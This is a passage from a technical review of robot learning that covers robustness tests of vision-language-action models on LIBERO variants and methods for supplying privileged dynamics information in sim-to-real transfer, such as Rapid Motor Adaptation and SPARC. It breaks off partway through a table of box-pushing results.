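Two extensions of LIBERO appeared in October 2025. One, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), changed the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. It tested OpenVLA and the company Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, all of which succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original tasks. The table shows success rates (%), averaged over the four suites.

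| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of objects | 93 | 91 | 96 |
| Wording of the instruction | 97 | 91 | 96 |
| Surroundings | 68 | 39 | 53 |
| Positions of objects | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Task | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The models did well when the practised movement was still correct and badly otherwise. In separate demonstrations, Zhou and colleagues replaced "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with a string of random letters, and the arm still picked up the dressing. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed where the bottle usually stood. These are individual examples without success counts.

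*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change: object layout, camera position, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. Moving the camera reduced π0's success rate from 94.2% to 15.8%, and changing the arm's starting pose reduced it to 6.6%. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% when the camera moved and to 37.2% when the starting pose changed. Rewording the instruction reduced the ten models' success rates by an average of 25.3 percentage points, less than any other change except the background.

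If rewording an instruction barely lowers a policy's success rate, the policy may handle many phrasings, or it may ignore the instruction. To tell which, Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite. When they named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to go for the original object. A high score on paraphrases is therefore not evidence that a policy will follow a changed goal.

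The same models depend heavily on language in some tasks. Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated LIBERO's instructions into nine other languages and tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. With French instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 97.6% of Object episodes, compared with 98.4% in English. On the Goal suite, both models succeeded about 98% of the time in English but only 6% to 17% of the time in each of the other languages. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so the starting image doesn't show which task to do. A policy that chose among the ten at random would succeed about 10% of the time.

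This fits the entropy argument well but is harder to reconcile with the blank-instruction test, in which Fei and colleagues reported a significant drop in performance only on the suite of long tasks.

### Why a policy can fail a changed task

The near-zero scores on changed tasks may partly result from a fault in the testing code. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, point out that LIBERO's usual code takes the instruction from the task file's name, and LIBERO-PRO doesn't change that name. A policy tested this way receives the old instruction while the simulator checks for the new goal, so it fails even if it follows its instruction perfectly. In the rewording test, the same fault would give the policy the original wording instead of the paraphrase.

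Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which published scores the fault affects. They cite an independent re-run, posted in an online issue thread, in which π0.5 succeeded on 4% of changed tasks with the old instruction and 26% with the new one. *Beyond Linear Decodability* reports an average success rate of 13.2% for π0.5 on LIBERO-CF, another test of changed instructions. The model therefore follows some changed instructions, but it succeeds far less often than on the original tasks, where its success rate is 97%. The fault also cannot explain Zhou and colleagues' results with random letters.

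Some of the tests change several things at once. LIBERO-PRO's new surroundings usually include a different table, which also sits in a different position relative to the robot. Xu and colleagues attribute the 1% success rate of one version of their own policy to that shift. A changed task may also require a movement the policy was not trained on, so a failure could come from a poor grasp or from ignoring the instruction. In Xu and colleagues' pick-and-place tests, π0.5 mostly failed because its grasp was inaccurate, even when it had interpreted the instruction correctly. A success rate alone cannot separate these causes, but recording which object the gripper approaches would help.

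### Training a policy to use its instruction

In December 2025, Xu and colleagues proposed BayesVLA, which splits the policy into two factors:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ πₚ(a | v) · L(ℓ | v, a)

The prior, πₚ, is trained without instructions and proposes actions that make sense in the scene. The likelihood, L, measures how well the instruction fits each proposed action. Suppose the prior gives an 80% probability to grasping the soup and 20% to grasping the sauce, because most demonstrations used the soup. The instruction is to grasp the sauce, and L is 0.05 for the soup and 0.9 for the sauce. Multiplying the prior by L gives 0.04 for the soup and 0.18 for the sauce, so after normalization the policy grasps the sauce with a probability of 82%.

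On the Object suite of LIBERO-PRO, BayesVLA succeeded on 10% of changed tasks, against 1% for π0.5 and none for OpenVLA or π0. Its advantage was larger on Xu and colleagues' own pick-and-place test, where it scored 84% against π0.5's 48% with familiar objects and 56% against 38% with new ones. The factorisation cannot supply information that the training data lack, so the likelihood can learn almost nothing when the image already determines the instruction. Xu and colleagues attribute the 10% score to LIBERO's lack of varied instructions.

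*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to the action expert, the part of many VLAs that generates movements. The action expert normally starts with random weights. Xu and colleagues argue that it then learns to rely on the image, and that its training updates damage the pretrained language network. APT first trains the action expert on images and actions alone, then adds the instructions and trains the whole policy. The table shows average success rates (%) on LIBERO-PRO. LangForce is an earlier method that trains the policy's actions to depend more strongly on the instruction.

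| Method | Positions changed | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21 | 1 |
| LangForce | 7 | 21 |
| APT | 27 | 28 |

LangForce follows changed instructions more often than π0.5 but does worse when objects move. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relies too much on language and too little on the image. APT does better than π0.5 in both tests, but this comparison is also uncertain because it is unclear which instruction π0.5 received.

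A comparison within one design is more informative. On the pick-and-place test, adding the first training stage to an otherwise similar policy raised success from 56% to 84% with new objects, and from 66% to 92% with new containers. On a physical arm, APT succeeded in 17 of 20 trials with new objects, against 11 of 20 for π0.5. With new objects, containers and surroundings together, APT succeeded in 28 of 40 trials and π0.5 in 16 of 40. When one instruction described two tasks in sequence, π0.5 nearly always failed. It typically tried to put every object into the storage box, including those for the second task.

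*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) reports another method, LDS, which raised average success on LIBERO-CF for every model in the paper's main comparison and largely preserved the models' scores on the original tasks.

### Scores in late 2026

Scores have risen considerably since the 2025 tests. On LIBERO-Plus, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 91.2% with reworded instructions, but only 58.4% with changed layouts. On LIBERO-PRO, two systems from November 2026 complete more than half of the changed tasks, using very different methods.

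Singh and Kanjilal built RageVLA, a small policy network with 0.21 billion parameters. They generated about 130,000 training episodes by moving and rotating the objects in LIBERO's demonstrations, transferring tasks to other scenes and paraphrasing the instructions. Because tasks are transferred, the same scene can appear with several instructions, which makes it harder to infer the task from the image alone. The policy also receives a list of the objects and their positions, which a separate network estimates from the camera image.

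RageVLA succeeded on 52% of changed tasks when given the new instruction, compared with 26% for π0.5 in the re-run. It succeeded on 59% of tasks with changed positions. To check whether the policy used the list, Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in it and left the images unchanged. Success on familiar Object tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. They did not test the new data and the list separately. The system recognises only LIBERO's objects.

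In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, a general reasoning model, by trial and error in simulation, without demonstrations. The model reasons in text before each movement. It succeeded on 74.4% of the original LIBERO tasks, well below π0.5's 96.9%, but on 57.4% when the task changed and 57.5% when the objects swapped places. Tang and colleagues compare the 57.4% with the published 0.75% for π0.5. In the re-run, π0.5 scored 26%, which makes the advantage smaller but still large.

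This model learned in LIBERO's own scenes, where the image often predicts the instruction. Such training does little to teach a model to use language, but it need not erase an ability the model already has. Tang and colleagues credit the model's reasoning, and its success on the original tasks fell to 21.9% when they set it to reason less. They did not train a comparable model without reasoning, so the contribution of trial-and-error training remains unclear.

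A version with further simulated training completed 18 of 30 trials on a physical two-armed robot that it had never controlled, while the original Qwen model completed none. The reasoning makes it slow, with each movement requiring about 4.3 seconds of computation even on a fast data-centre processor.

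## Transfer trials on legged robots and unseen racing cars

Privileged information, such as the exact friction under a robot's feet, makes training easier, but a policy that takes it as an input cannot run on a machine that lacks it. Engineers use such facts in three main ways:

- They give the facts only to the value function, called the critic in this setting.
- They train a teacher policy that receives the facts, then train a student policy to imitate it from the robot's own sensors.
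- They train the policy with the facts as an input, then replace that input with an estimate from recent motion.

### Facts that only the critic receives

In the puck experiment, only the critic received the mass and friction. The training algorithm compares each action's result with the return the critic predicts. Suppose an average push leads to a return of −10 with a light box and −30 with a heavy one. Without the mass, the critic predicts −20 for both, so an average push looks 10 points better than expected with the light box and 10 points worse with the heavy one. These errors cancel over many episodes, but they slow learning. A critic that receives the mass predicts −10 and −30, so the comparison shows only the effect of the push.

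Many recent robots are trained with a privileged critic, which receives information that the policy does not. In *Around the World* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot weighing 270 grams, the critic receives 22 numbers that are withheld from the deployed policy, including the body's velocity, its mass and the random pushes that the simulator applies. *Stay Seated* (2026) trains a humanoid to move around on a chair with casters, using 96 inputs for the policy and 217 for the critic. *PTLD* (2026), on robot hands with touch sensors, uses a privileged critic instead of a two-phase method because it needs only one training step.

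A better critic gives the policy no extra information after training. The policy still has to learn from reward alone how to interpret its sensor readings, and *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) warns that this can limit complex behaviour when the critic receives much more information than the policy.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SleepWalking*, strengthen the training signal by using privileged facts as targets. Their simulated humanoid walks over stairs and slopes without a camera. During training, an extra network reconstructs the robot's next velocity and the height of the surrounding terrain from the policy's memory, which trains the policy to keep this information in its memory. The policy never receives the extra network's outputs, and the robot runs without that network after training.

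The simulator made the terrain harder as the robots improved. The highest average difficulty level was 4.15 for a policy without memory, 4.82 for an earlier method that passes its estimates to the policy, and 5.54 for the new method. A policy that received the true terrain heights reached 5.89. But the new method followed the commanded forward speed less accurately than the earlier one.

As with the arm and the box, evidence of the stairs came only after contact. When a foot hit the first stair, the ground that Pan and colleagues reconstructed from the memory was still nearly flat, with an estimated slope of 0.175 radians against a true value of about 0.3. About 0.4 seconds later the estimate overshot to more than 0.5, and after about half a second the reconstruction looked like a staircase.

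### What a student cannot copy

Imitation gives the student a more direct signal than reward, because the teacher supplies a correct action for every state. But a student trained only on the teacher's episodes has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. DAgger, a standard remedy, lets the student act and records what the teacher would have done in each state the student reaches. Yu and colleagues used the same idea in 2017 to retrain their estimator on data from the joined system.

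A student policy can perform nearly as well as its teacher when its sensors provide the information it needs. In *APEX* (2026), a humanoid learns to climb on and off high platforms. Across 1,000 simulated environments, specialised teachers succeeded in 98.8% of climbs up and 99.9% of climbs down. A single student trained to imitate all of them succeeded in 98.6% and 99.0%, respectively.

Imitation fails when the student has to look for information that the teacher already has. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives the example of an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher receives the goal's location and walks straight to it. The student can see only one square away, so it should choose a direction, walk until it sees the end, and turn back if the goal is not there. The teacher never demonstrates this search. At each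 position in the middle, the teacher goes left in half of the tasks and right in the other half, so a student that matches those proportions moves at random.

If each end is 10 squares away, the teacher takes 10 steps and the best possible student takes 19 on average. A student that moves at random until it sees an end, then walks directly to the goal, takes 91. Memory does not help it search, because its history contains no information about where the goal is until it sees an end. DAgger does not help either. It corrects for the states the student visits, but the teacher's actions still depend on facts the student lacks (*RAIL*, 2026).

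*Look Before You LEAP* (2026) describes the same problem in models that answer questions about images. The teacher receives an enlarged crop of the relevant area, so the student cannot learn from its answers when or where to zoom in. A policy trained on reward with a privileged critic can in principle learn to search, because searching increases its return, but it has to discover how by trial and error.

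One remedy is to give the teacher less information. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) chooses the teacher's inputs based on what the student can infer. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) gives contact information to the critic but not to the teacher, which performs well without it. In *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), a robot arm inserts a peg using camera images. An exact description of the peg's pose would distinguish orientations that look identical to the camera, so the teacher receives a three-dimensional outline of the scene instead. The student reached 98% to 99% success in simulation, with starting positions and rewards that also account for the peg's symmetry.

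Another remedy changes what the teacher learns. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) reduces the teacher's reward when its actions differ from the student's, which favours behaviour that the student can copy. *RAIL* found that this narrowed the gap between teacher and student partly by making the teacher worse. RAIL's own method removes information that only the teacher has from the teacher's internal summary of the state. In two test tasks the student matched a perfect teacher, and in a third it scored 0.98, which was 0.01 below its teacher.

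If the sensors can never reveal a fact, changing the loss cannot recover it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that either the student policy must then learn a response that works without the fact, or the robot needs another sensor.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

In Rapid Motor Adaptation, the student learns to imitate the teacher's description of the environment instead of its actions. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed the method in *RMA* for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms. They trained the robot's controller in two phases, both in simulation.

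In the first phase, the policy receives three things:

- the state x, which has 30 numbers: the angles and speeds of 12 joints, the body's roll and pitch, and whether each foot is touching the ground;
- the previous action, which has 12 target joint angles;
- a summary z of the environment, which has eight numbers.

An encoder μ computes z from 17 privileged values, e. Three of them give the payload's mass and position, 12 give the strength of each motor, and the other two are the friction and the local terrain height:

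z = μ(e), a = π(x, previous action, z)

Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the encoder learns to keep whatever helps the robot walk. It can merge values that require the same response, just as the product of mass and friction combined those two values for the slowly pushed boxes. This phase used 1.2 billion simulated steps and took about a day on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

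In the second phase, an adaptation module φ learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

ẑ = φ(recent states and actions), with the loss ‖ẑ − z‖²

The simulator still supplies e, so the encoder can compute the correct z for every example. The policy acts on the estimate ẑ while φ trains, so the training data include the stumbles that poor estimates cause. This phase took another three hours.

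On the robot, the policy runs 100 times per second and the adaptation module 10 times per second. The policy uses the latest ẑ without waiting for a new one. The robot has to react to its joint angles immediately, but friction and payload usually change more slowly, so a small onboard computer can run the adaptation module less often. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single policy that read the whole history directly. It produced an unnatural gait and could run only 10 times per second on the robot.

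The policy received the correct z during training, so training did not encourage movements that reveal the environment. Walking provides much of that information anyway, because each step tests the ground and the load. The method would be less suitable for the corridor, where the agent has to search before it can learn anything.

### Simulated and physical tests of the A1

Kumar and colleagues tested the method in simulation on slightly wider ranges of settings than in training, such as payloads of up to 7 kilograms instead of 6. The settings changed at random during each episode, about once every 100 steps on average. The results are averages over three training runs, with 1,000 episodes each.

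| Policy | Success (%) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| True z | 76.2 | 1.35 |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5 | 1.34 |
| Domain randomisation, no context | 62.4 | 1.13 |
| Estimate of the 17 original values | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| Adaptation module switched off | 52.1 | 1.15 |
| Search for z using trial runs | 41.7 | 0.95 |

The estimated summary worked nearly as well as the true one. Estimating the 17 original values led to more falls than using no context, which suggests that compressing them matters. The search method used 40,000 steps of trial runs to find a summary, but the settings kept changing, so that summary was soon out of date.

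Kumar and colleagues tested Rapid Motor Adaptation on the physical robot against the manufacturer's controller and against their own policy with the adaptation module switched off. They ran five indoor trials per method and task, or two if a method failed badly. Rapid Motor Adaptation crossed a mattress and uneven foam every time and stepped down 15 centimetres in 80% of trials. It also had a high success rate with payloads of up to 12 kilograms, twice the training maximum. The manufacturer's controller's performance began to worsen at 8 kilograms. With the module off, the robot rarely fell at higher payloads, but it stopped moving forward.

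With plastic covers on its feet, the robot succeeded in 90% of runs across an oily plastic sheet. In one recorded run, two of the eight numbers in ẑ changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed after its gait recovered. Outdoors, it never failed on sand, mud or tall grass. It succeeded in 70% of trials down a flight of stairs on a hiking trail and in 80% across piles of cement and pebbles. It had not trained on stairs or on soft or shifting ground.

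The indoor comparison shows that this policy needs its adaptation module, but not that the method beats domain randomisation on hardware, because Kumar and colleagues limited the physical baselines to avoid damaging the robot. In simulation, switching off the module gave a weaker baseline than training without context (52.1% against 62.4%). The outdoor trials had no comparison policy.

### Humanoids in 2026

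Humanoid systems from 2026 still use this design. *ECHO* (2026) turns language into whole-body motion. It estimates the teacher's summary from recent sensor readings, then briefly trains the student on reward. *Reflex* (2026) estimates the summary from colour and depth images, so that a humanoid can respond to a moving box.

In *SplitAdapter*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a Unitree G1 humanoid that picks up a box, carries it and puts it down. They froze the weights of an already trained box-carrying policy, then trained an additional network to estimate from recent history the box's mass and the probability that the robot is holding it. The product of these two is the effective payload, which is close to zero before the robot lifts the box.

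The network also produces two learned summaries, one trained to help predict the box's motion and the other to help predict the robot's. A training penalty discourages each summary from containing the other's information. The estimates then scale and shift the values inside the frozen policy. The table shows how often the physical robot completed the whole task, with pickup and placement heights of 0, 30 and 60 centimetres.

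| Box | Original policy | SplitAdapter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 4 kg | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 6 kg | 2 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

Estimating the load made no difference with the lightest box but a large difference with the heaviest, which was outside the training range. Kang and colleagues compared other adaptation methods only in simulation. With 6-kilogram boxes, the original policy completed 15 of 30 simulated trials, and an earlier method with a single learned summary completed 18. A version of SplitAdapter with a single summary completed 24, and the full version completed 28.

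Keeping the two summaries separate therefore explains only part of the improvement. The explicit mass estimate may explain some of the rest, although Kumar and colleagues got worse results when they estimated physical values directly. These results are compatible because lifting a box gives a robot good evidence of the box's mass, whereas the effects of 12 motor strengths and a friction coefficient are much harder to tell apart.

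### SPARC: training both policies at once

Rapid Motor Adaptation requires someone to decide when the first phase is finished and which saved version of the policy, called a checkpoint, to use in the second. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, removed this choice by training both parts together. An expert policy receives the true context through an encoder, and an adapter policy uses an estimate from the last 50 steps. SPARC repeats four operations:

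1. The adapter policy acts, and the algorithm stores each step with the recent history and the true context.
2. Reinforcement learning updates the expert policy and its encoder from the stored steps.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the adapter's history network so that its output matches the encoder's.
4. The algorithm copies the expert's other layers into the adapter.

Rapid Motor Adaptation trains the history network after the encoder has stopped changing, while SPARC trains both in a single phase, so its history network has to follow a changing encoder. *RAIWAY* (2026) describes Regularized Online Adaptation, another single-phase method, which also keeps the encoder's privileged summary predictable from the robot's history. SPARC adjusts only the history network to reduce the mismatch between its output and the encoder's.

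Grooten and colleagues tested SPARC in Gran Turismo 7, a detailed racing simulator. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual they were in features such as mass, size, weight distribution and engine type. They trained on the roughly 400 most typical cars and tested on the rest, which included a racing kart and a large pickup truck.

The score is the policy's lap time divided by that of the game's built-in driver, so lower is better. A car that does not finish a lap gets a score of 2. Each cell below gives the average score on unseen cars and the percentage of those cars that finished a lap, over three training runs.

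| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 1.064 / 95.2% | 1.175 / 81.9% | 0.956 / 100% |
| History as a direct input | 1.083 / 92.6% | 1.120 / 86.7% | 0.955 / 99.3% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 1.056 / 97.1% | 1.300 / 78.0% | 0.967 / 100% |
| SPARC | 1.049 / 98.1% | 1.120 / 89.0% | 0.963 / 100% |
| True context | 1.135 / 90.9% | 1.118 / 89.6% | 1.135 / 85.3% |

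On the short, partly unpaved Rallycross track, a policy with neither context nor history was faster than SPARC and also finished with every car. On Grand Valley, SPARC finished with only about one more car than Rapid Motor Adaptation. On the Nürburgring, SPARC's score was just 0.0005 better than that of the policy with history as a direct input, far less than the variation between training runs. The clearest difference was in the share of cars that finished on the Nürburgring, which was 11 percentage points higher for SPARC than for Rapid Motor Adaptation.

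SPARC scores well because it finishes more laps, not because it drives faster. Counting only finished laps, its average on the Nürburgring is about 1.01, against 0.99 for the policy with history as a direct input (lower is faster). On Grand Valley, the averages are 1.03 and 1.01. These averages don't show that SPARC drives the same cars more slowly, because the additional cars it finished with may be especially slow or hard to drive.

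The policy given the true context did best on familiar cars on all three tracks but worst on unseen cars on two of them. As in Yu and colleagues' swing-up experiment, accurate context values outside the training range did not guarantee good actions.

In a more controlled test, Grooten and colleagues varied the engine power and mass of one car. They trained the policies on 75% to 125% of the normal values and tested them on 50% to 150%. Inside the training range, SPARC and Rapid Motor Adaptation had the same average score. Outside it, SPARC finished in 99.9% of settings with a score of 0.991, and Rapid Motor Adaptation finished in 99.2% with a score of 1.000.

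An update to the game's physics provided another test. With unseen cars on Grand Valley, the share that finished fell from 98% to 97% for SPARC, from 95% to 82% for Rapid Motor Adaptation, and from 94% to 73% for the policy that takes history as a direct input. Grooten and colleagues report these figures without error ranges. On familiar cars, the policy given the true context still performed best after the update.

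### Whether a fixed checkpoint is the problem

Grooten and colleagues believe that SPARC does better than Rapid Motor Adaptation because its history network learns from many successive versions of the encoder. Rapid Motor Adaptation's history network learns from a single checkpoint, so it may fit some contexts well and others badly.

Some of the results fit this explanation. On the Nürburgring, Rapid Motor Adaptation finished with 88% of the familiar cars, while SPARC finished with 96% and the policy given the true context finished with 99%. So nearly all of those cars can get around the track, and something in the two-phase procedure reduced performance. But the cause could be an unlucky choice of checkpoint, a history network that learned poorly, or a weakness of relying on any single checkpoint.

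Rapid Motor Adaptation also differs from SPARC in training its driving layers only on episodes in which the policy has the true context. SPARC trains them on episodes that the adapter produces, including its mistakes. Grooten and colleagues partly tested the effect of this difference by letting the expert drive during SPARC's training. The share of unseen cars that finished on the Nürburgring fell from 89.0% to 85.4%, still well above the 78.0% for Rapid Motor Adaptation. Which policy drives during training therefore seems to explain some, but not most, of the gap.

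A direct test would run the second phase of Rapid Motor Adaptation from several checkpoints and compare the results. If the results varied widely, or if training on several checkpoints together removed the gap, the explanation would be much stronger. Grooten and colleagues did not run this test. They ran all their experiments in simulators and leave physical robots to future work.

### Searching for the best context input

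An estimator trained in simulation may misread a real machine that moves unlike any simulated one. Yu, Liu and Turk (2018), in *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization*, avoid estimation and treat the context input as a control to adjust. They start with the universal policy of 2017, π(o, μ), where o is the observation and μ the dynamics parameters. On the target system, they try different values of μ and keep the one that earns the highest return:

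μ* = argmax J_target(π(·, μ))

The μ that produces the best behaviour does not have to describe the target system accurately. Suppose a 12-kilogram robot has worn motors that deliver only 80% of the commanded force, and its policy has an input for payload but none for motor strength. To support its own weight, the robot needs the commands that would normally support 15 kilograms. A search could therefore settle on a payload of 3 kilograms even when the robot carries nothing.

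The search uses an evolutionary algorithm called CMA. It draws several values of μ, runs the policy with each, and draws the next values closer to those that worked best. It needs only a total score for each run, such as the distance covered before a fall.

Yu, Liu and Turk tested the method by moving policies between simulators, or between simpler and more realistic models of a robot. For a one-legged hopper, every method failed when training had varied only two parameters. When it had varied five, only the search succeeded, even though the alternatives received the same amount of further training on the target. The search also worked with a soft foot, which no value of μ could represent. But it only matched domain randomisation for a two-legged walker, and the 2017 method that estimates μ from recent motion for a cheetah-like robot. They ran each experiment three times, all in simulation.

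A physical test followed in 2019. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Biped Locomotion*, used a Darwin OP2, a small two-legged robot with 20 motors. Their method has three stages:

1. They record the robot moving its joints, standing and falling, and use the recordings to find plausible ranges for 14 simulator parameters.
2. They train a projected universal policy in simulation. One network compresses the 14 parameters to three numbers, and the policy receives those three numbers with the state.
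3. They search over the three numbers on the physical robot.

The compression works because different physical changes can affect the best policy in similar ways. A heavier limb, for instance, has much the same effect as a different torque limit on its motor. Searching only three numbers also requires fewer trials. The first five settings were random, and Bayesian optimisation selected the next 20, using earlier results to choose settings that were promising or whose outcomes were uncertain. The 25 trials took less than 15 minutes.

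Yu and colleagues then ran each policy five times for walking forwards, backwards and sideways. Only their projected policy reached the edge of the test surface, 0.8 metres away. A policy trained on the single best-fitting simulator and a policy trained with domain randomisation both lost their balance sooner. The projected policy took larger steps than the randomised one, and its results varied more. It had also used 25 trials on the walking task, while the baselines had used none. Yu and colleagues argue that this was too little data to retrain the baselines, because the trials gave fewer than 2,500 time steps and a single training update in simulation used 20,000.

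This kind of search suits a robot whose physical quirks, such as those of its motors and joints, stay the same. It produces one setting, so unlike Rapid Motor Adaptation, it cannot adjust when the floor changes from dry to oily within a few steps. The robot may also fall during any trial.

### Retraining on data from the real robot

Estimators and searches both choose among behaviours that the policy learned in simulation. In *FADA*, Xie, Sobanbabu and colleagues (2026) argue that this limits precision when the real dynamics differ from the simulated ones, so they change some of the policy's weights on the target machine. They first train a privileged teacher, then a student with two parts. A planner predicts the sensor readings that should come next, and an inverse dynamics model chooses the action that should produce them.

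The method adapts to a real robot by retraining only the inverse dynamics model on about two minutes of the robot's movement. Each recorded action is a correct example of how to produce the movement that followed it, even if that movement was not the intended one. Hindsight experience replay uses failed attempts to reach a goal in a similar way. Retraining therefore needs no reward, expert demonstrations or measurement of friction or payload. After retraining, a Unitree G1 accurately followed a line on a slope and a Booster T1 pulled a 6-kilogram laundry basket across a finish line, tasks they had failed before.

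*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) uses more real data to handle larger changes. For each new condition, it collects about 30 minutes of walking data from 20 different policies, uses the data to correct a learned model of the dynamics, and retrains the original policy inside that model. The original policy, trained with domain randomisation, failed every trial, both with a 15-kilogram payload and on oily plastic. The retrained policies succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on the oily plastic.

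Kumar and colleagues rejected real-world data collection because even three to five minutes of walking on difficult ground with an unadapted policy could damage the robot. Their A1 robot crossed oily plastic without such data, but the two methods were tested on different robots and used different training ranges, so the results do not show which is better.

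## A robot-arm trial comparing ways to supply the dynamics

Studies of legged robots rarely show which way of training an estimator works best, because they also differ in their robots, tasks and training ranges. Iannotta and colleagues removed most of these differences. They compared five kinds of policy, first on a simulated pendulum and then on an arm that pushes a box, and trained them all with the same algorithm, SAC, on the same ranges of randomised contexts. One policy was context-agnostic, one was an oracle, and the other three each used an estimator trained on either parameter regression, next-state prediction or the policy loss.

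For every training run, Iannotta and colleagues tested many checkpoints on a set of validation contexts, then scored the best one on separate test contexts. Validation alone took 20,000 simulated episodes for each pushing policy.

### The pendulum

The first task was CARL's Pendulum, with gravity, rod length and mass each ranging from 0.1 to 2 times the normal value. Iannotta and colleagues sampled 7 contexts when they varied one parameter, 49 when they varied two and 343 when they varied all three. The table gives average returns over ten training runs for some of these combinations, using transformers as the estimators. Returns closer to zero are better.

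| What varied | Agnostic | Parameter regression | Next-state prediction | Policy loss | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | −355 | −305 | −316 | −318 | −280 |
| Length | −348 | −212 | −240 | −221 | −160 |
| Mass | −175 | −163 | −175 | −165 | −148 |
| Length and mass | −530 | −283 | −356 | −258 | −240 |
| All three | −575 | −420 | −415 | −382 | −384 |

Knowing the length was worth 188 points to the oracle, while knowing the mass was worth only 27. The physics helps explain the difference. If θ is the rod's angle from upright and u is the motor's torque, the rod's angular acceleration is

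(3g / 2l) · sin θ + 3u / (ml²)

Halving the length l doubles the effect of gravity and quadruples the effect of the motor. Halving the mass m doubles the effect of the motor but doesn't change the effect of gravity.

Benjamins and colleagues found no meaningful average benefit from giving Pendulum policies the rod length. Their rods were between 1 and 2.2 times the normal length, while this experiment included rods a tenth of the normal length, on which the motor has 100 times its usual effect. The wider range is probably the main reason the results differ. Choosing the best checkpoint may also have helped, because it discards policies that got worse late in training.

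When all three parameters varied, the policy loss recovered all of the oracle's advantage over the agnostic policy, and the other two losses recovered more than 80% of it. The policy loss and the oracle differed by two points, much less than the variation between runs.

Parameter regression has a particular difficulty in this case. The equation depends on the three parameters only through g/l and ml², so different pendulums can behave identically:

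| Pendulum | Gravity (m/s²) | Length (m) | Mass (kg) | g/l | ml² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 0.8 | 1.56 | 10 | 1 |

The estimator cannot distinguish A from B using any history, but the regression loss penalises it for failing to do so. The policy loss has no such penalty, which may be why it did significantly better here. This can't be the whole explanation, because with transformers the policy loss also did significantly better when only length and mass varied, and in that case the motion does determine both values. With LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, the two losses did not differ significantly in any combination.

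Two numbers are enough in principle to describe any of these pendulums, but estimators limited to two did worse than those that could output four. Going from two numbers to four raised the return from −432 to −382 with the policy loss, and from −482 to −415 with next-state prediction. The extra numbers may make a good summary easier to learn.

### Why a longer history did not help

Iannotta and colleagues also varied the number of recent steps given to the estimator, from 10 to 30. With a transformer and parameter regression, the return fell from −391 with 10 steps to −432 with 30. With next-state prediction, it fell from −405 to −423. With the policy loss, it hardly changed up to 25 steps, then dropped to −411 at 30.

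A longer history adds little information in this task. The simulated pendulum has no sensor noise, so each step gives one exact equation for the two unknowns, g/l and ml². Two steps with sufficiently different angles and torques are enough to solve for both.

A longer window also takes longer to fill. The estimators trained on full windows, but each test episode starts with an empty one. With a 30-step window, the policy acts on estimates from incomplete histories for the first 30 steps, when it has to start swinging the rod upwards. Iannotta and colleagues say this probably caused the lower scores. If they are right, including short histories in training should remove much of the loss. Longer windows could still be useful on a real robot with noisy sensors.

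How an estimator combines the steps mattered more than how many there were. The simplest design processes each step separately and averages the results, so a step that reveals a lot about the dynamics counts only as much as one that reveals nothing. Policies with this design did worse than the agnostic policy in 9 of 21 comparisons, although often by only a few points. LSTMs and transformers, which can give some steps more weight than others, were much more reliable.

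### Pushing a box with a real arm

In the second task, a Franka Emika Panda arm used a vertical cylinder to push a 17-by-10.5-centimetre box. The policy received the tool's position, the box's position and orientation, and its own previous action. It chose how far to move the tool's target position in each horizontal direction. An attempt succeeded if the box came within 3 centimetres of its destination within 250 steps.

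The simulator varied the box's mass from 0.1 to 1 kilogram, its friction with the table from 0.2 to 0.8 and its friction with the tool from 0.1 to 0.5. A harder version also moved the centre of mass by up to 4 centimetres either way along the box's longer side. Both versions randomised the starting positions, the duration of each action and the errors in tracking the box. The policies trained on 400 contexts, with 50 more for validation and 50 for testing. All the estimators were LSTMs.

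For the physical tests, Iannotta and colleagues combined three table surfaces with four boxes in 12 set-ups. In the easier version, the boxes had different fillings and weighed between 283 and 824 grams. In the harder version, internal dividers also held the filling off-centre. Each method had three training runs, and each trained policy made five attempts per set-up, or 60 in total. The table gives the average return, then the average success rate.

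| Policy | Simulation, centre of mass fixed | Real arm, centre of mass fixed | Simulation, centre of mass varies | Real arm, centre of mass varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | −286 / 97% | – | −299 / 95% | – |
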